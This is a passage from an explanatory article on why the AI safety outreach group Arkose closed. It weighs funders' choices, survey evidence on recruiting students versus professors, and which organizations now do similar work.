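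Asya lists alienating people "who would otherwise have been sympathetic" as one way capacity-building can do harm. This is the closest any funder has come to stating the fear Arkose suspected funders had. However, Asya was writing about capacity-building in general, doesn't mention Arkose, and thinks the benefits of capacity-building have substantially outweighed the harm.

Coefficient Giving's published criteria don't obviously exclude a project like Arkose. Its open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, has no deadline and covers career advising, with 80,000 Hours and Successif, a nonprofit for mid-career and senior professionals, as examples. It also covers events that introduce a new audience to the risks, such as FAR.AI's New Orleans workshop. Asya's own list of projects worth starting includes introductory workshops for academics and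 programs for mid-career professionals in the Bay Area, but doesn't mention one-to-one calls with professors.

The same funder says it has too few people to give its money away. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent. This shortage might explain why applicants hear so little, but not why funders that had looked at Arkose found it not quite good enough.

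### Why the workshops had more to live on

The capacity-building team's biggest grantees include FAR.AI's events, MATS and 80,000 Hours. Its support for FAR.AI began before Arkose ran into trouble. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records a grant of $1.8 million over two years for events, outreach and other programs. That averages $900,000 a year, three times what Arkose thought it needed.

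FAR.AI then secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, the year Arkose closed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names four principal supporters besides Coefficient Giving, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had funded Arkose. FAR.AI didn't publish how much of the money was for events. It planned to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start a governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year, and increase the Alignment Workshops from two a year to three. It held two in 2026, but it also ran the verification workshop and planned the one in Cambridge.

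Nobody has said that funders compared calls with workshops and chose workshops, and FAR.AI and Arkose differed in many other ways. FAR.AI also does research, which several of its funders support for its own sake, and it can lose a donor without closing. Arkose had one main program and one large grant. Donors may also value the workshops for connecting people who already work on safety, which Arkose's calls were not meant to do.

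When an outreach organization depends on a few donors and doesn't know why they rejected its application, it can't tell whether to improve its calls, measure them better or stop. Arkose still thinks the right team could do this outreach well, but a new team would also have to guess what the funders had objected to.

### The evidence for students

Asya's main evidence that capacity-building works is a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. It covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers in their own words.

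Eighty-two people (25%) named a university group, the most common answer. Twenty percent named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization the team was funding.

Asya acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The team found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, and people may have thought of projects the team funded because it was asking. The answers also mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. FAR.AI's workshops began in February 2023 and Arkose's calls that December, so neither had much chance of being mentioned.

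A more basic problem for anyone choosing between students and professors is that the survey began with people who were already in the field or close to it. This shows which routes those people took, but not how many others tried each route and went no further. The following numbers are invented to show how much this can matter:

| | Students | Professors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People contacted | 10,000 | 300 |
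| People who enter the field | 100 | 6 |
| Share of all entrants | 94% | 6% |
| Share of those contacted who enter | 1% | 2% |

In a survey of the 106 entrants, outreach to students would look about 17 times as important, even though each professor contacted was twice as likely to enter as each student contacted. A funder would also need to know what each contact cost and how much research each entrant went on to do. The real survey gave every respondent equal weight.

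A professor is also unlikely to name a university group as a major influence, because most groups exist for students. A professor who takes up safety research without leaving the university may not appear on a list drawn from safety organizations and AI companies. The 25% is therefore almost no evidence about whether professors can be persuaded, though it is good evidence that student groups mattered to many people now in the field.

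Some student groups have more direct evidence. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 of their group's members found roles in AI safety that year. They call it an outlier year, and some of the 15 would surely have found such roles anyway. Still, Arkose never published a comparable number. Student groups have also spread quickly. *AI safety university groups* counted 16 with significant AI safety activities in 2022, and about 30 by November of that year.

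Students can take a long time to become useful, though. Someone gave Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He began doing safety research on the side in 2022 and founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, after attending MATS in 2023. The book was a cheap intervention, but it took about seven years to lead to any research, and Hobbhahn is one of the successes Asya picked out. One reply to Asya's post put the delay at less than a year in many cases, even for some university students.

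### The evidence for professors

The argument for reaching professors is that they can do research now, supervise students and make the subject respectable. A count of people who entered the field doesn't measure these benefits, so the choice between professors and students depends on how much more a professor is worth than a student.

The weights in the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model give one answer. With its 20% annual discount, a professor who worked on safety full-time for the rest of a career would be worth about 45 years of an average scientist's work today. A student who spent five years on a PhD in the same topic and then stayed in research would be worth about 1.3, because the model counts a PhD student's hour as a tenth of a scientist's and most of the career comes later. One professor would therefore be worth about 35 students. If a professor counted as only one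 scientist, the ratio would be nearer four. (Both figures ignore people leaving the field and changes in productivity with age.)

These ratios apply to professors who switch completely to safety, and there is little evidence that calls often lead to this. Only three of the first 115 people who gave Arkose feedback reported a significant change of path. A professor who spends a tenth of their time on safety would be worth 3.5 students at the higher weight and less than half a student at the lower one.

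Time pressure strengthens the case for reaching people who already have the skills. One commenter on Asya's post expected that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems, and would already spend less on reaching beginners. Professors have a head start, but AI could overtake them too. Another commenter thought that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI. If so, a professor's public standing may matter more than their papers.

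The possible shortage of supervisors is a stronger argument for reaching professors, since beginners already have a well-developed route into the field. They can go from an online course to a bootcamp, a part-time project with a mentor and then MATS, which Transformer reports is nearly as competitive to get into as Harvard. Arkose said that if the field had enough researchers, it might concentrate on academics, who can do safety research with little or no help from the existing safety community, though they would still find it hard without dedicated funding.

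Finding that money could be difficult. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building call is unlikely to support an academic lab's general research, though it may pay for training or events that the lab hosts. A professor who is persuaded must apply to another program or funder for research funding.

### Are universities still the right place?

AI companies and nonprofits, which have more money and move faster than universities, do more and more of the safety work, according to Transformer. An average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world." On this view, outreach to professors recruits people in the slower and poorer part of the field.

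An organization can't simply approach company researchers instead. Gates looked into helping OpenAI and DeepMind interest their own staff in safety, and concluded after talking to people that the companies mostly needed insiders to do this work.

The reply is that the field needs academics because they are outside it. Many safety researchers live near each other, work together and depend on the same donors, and Transformer argues that this lets a few ideas dominate without enough scrutiny. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) One paper that Transformer discusses compares research on scheming AI systems with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper warns that people writing about scheming, who largely belong to one close community, may over-interpret their results in the same way.

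Companies also have the problem of judging their own products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. A tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result without asking a communications department.

Transformer reports that overworked academic reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. But even imperfect outside review might catch some problems that a group of friends would miss, such as reinventing a method that another field already has. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability do this.

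If scrutiny is the reason to approach professors, outreach organizations should judge their success differently. A professor who reads the safety literature after a call, finds a serious flaw in it and is still not worried about extinction would probably have reported no acceleration to Arkose, yet that might be one of the most useful results of a call. Professors should also not depend on money from the funders whose grantees they are criticizing, so a researcher with a university salary and a government grant is better placed than one whose lab depends on Coefficient Giving's money.

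### Who does this work now?

Arkose has no obvious successor. When it closed, one reader knew of no other organization doing the same work. Someone may be emailing professors privately, but the programs that advertise publicly serve different people than Arkose did or reach them in other ways.

The closest example is FAR.AI's Cambridge workshop for academics in September 2026. It was invitation-only, but people could apply, according to *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*. Such an invitation is still direct contact with a researcher, though it leads to a group event rather than a private conversation about the person's own work.

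Most other programs for experienced people look for different skills. Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley that same month, was for mid-career and senior professionals and sought skills including management, law, communications and cybersecurity. Applicants needed a working knowledge of AI safety, which would have ruled out many of the people Arkose emailed. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that more than 700 people applied, so the organizers expanded the event, but they still rejected most applicants. Plenty of experienced people evidently want to move into the field. But these applicants had to hear of the workshop and choose to apply, so we can't infer from their numbers how professors who have never considered the field would respond to an email.

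Successif is more like Arkose in that it offers career help. Its online session *Career Transition Strategies*, which 59 people attended, was for professionals with at least five years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety. A professor who wants to keep the same job but change research topics needs a different kind of help.

Arkose's method has also found new supporters. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post, argues that organizers should pick accomplished people by their record and invite them instead of waiting for applications. The model is Praxis, an event whose organizers looked up the most successful debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programs. The post suggests doing the same for mathematicians and physicists, and claims that a week of reading and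 a weekend workshop could teach them enough about AI safety to be useful. One commenter was skeptical of this, and thought the obstacles newcomers face may help select for commitment. This worry is reasonable for hiring, but a professor who keeps their job and studies a safety problem with two students doesn't need to be committed to the whole cause.

Funders can also reach professors through their universities. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz passed Coefficient Giving's request for capacity-building proposals on to its science faculty (*Open call*, 2026). A message like this can't answer a skeptic's questions, but it costs the funder almost nothing and comes from an office that professors already deal with.

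Vael Gates, who has the most experience with these conversations, has moved on to other work. After leaving Arkose, Gates was Head of Content at FAR.AI, planning the programs of its events, according to the staff page *Vael Gates*. In January 2026, Gates founded Humans in Control, which organizes volunteers to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The group considers a lack of political will the main obstacle to such safeguards. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as the group's director on August 10, and Gates is looking for another role.

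Victoria Brook, Arkose's last director, offered to advise anyone who wanted to try something similar. Arkose expected its website to stay online but be updated less often, which is a particular problem for its list of grants and jobs with deadlines. The site's database of researchers interested in AI safety should stay accurate for longer. It mainly lists professors and notes which of them are looking for PhD students or postdocs, so students can still use it to find a supervisor.
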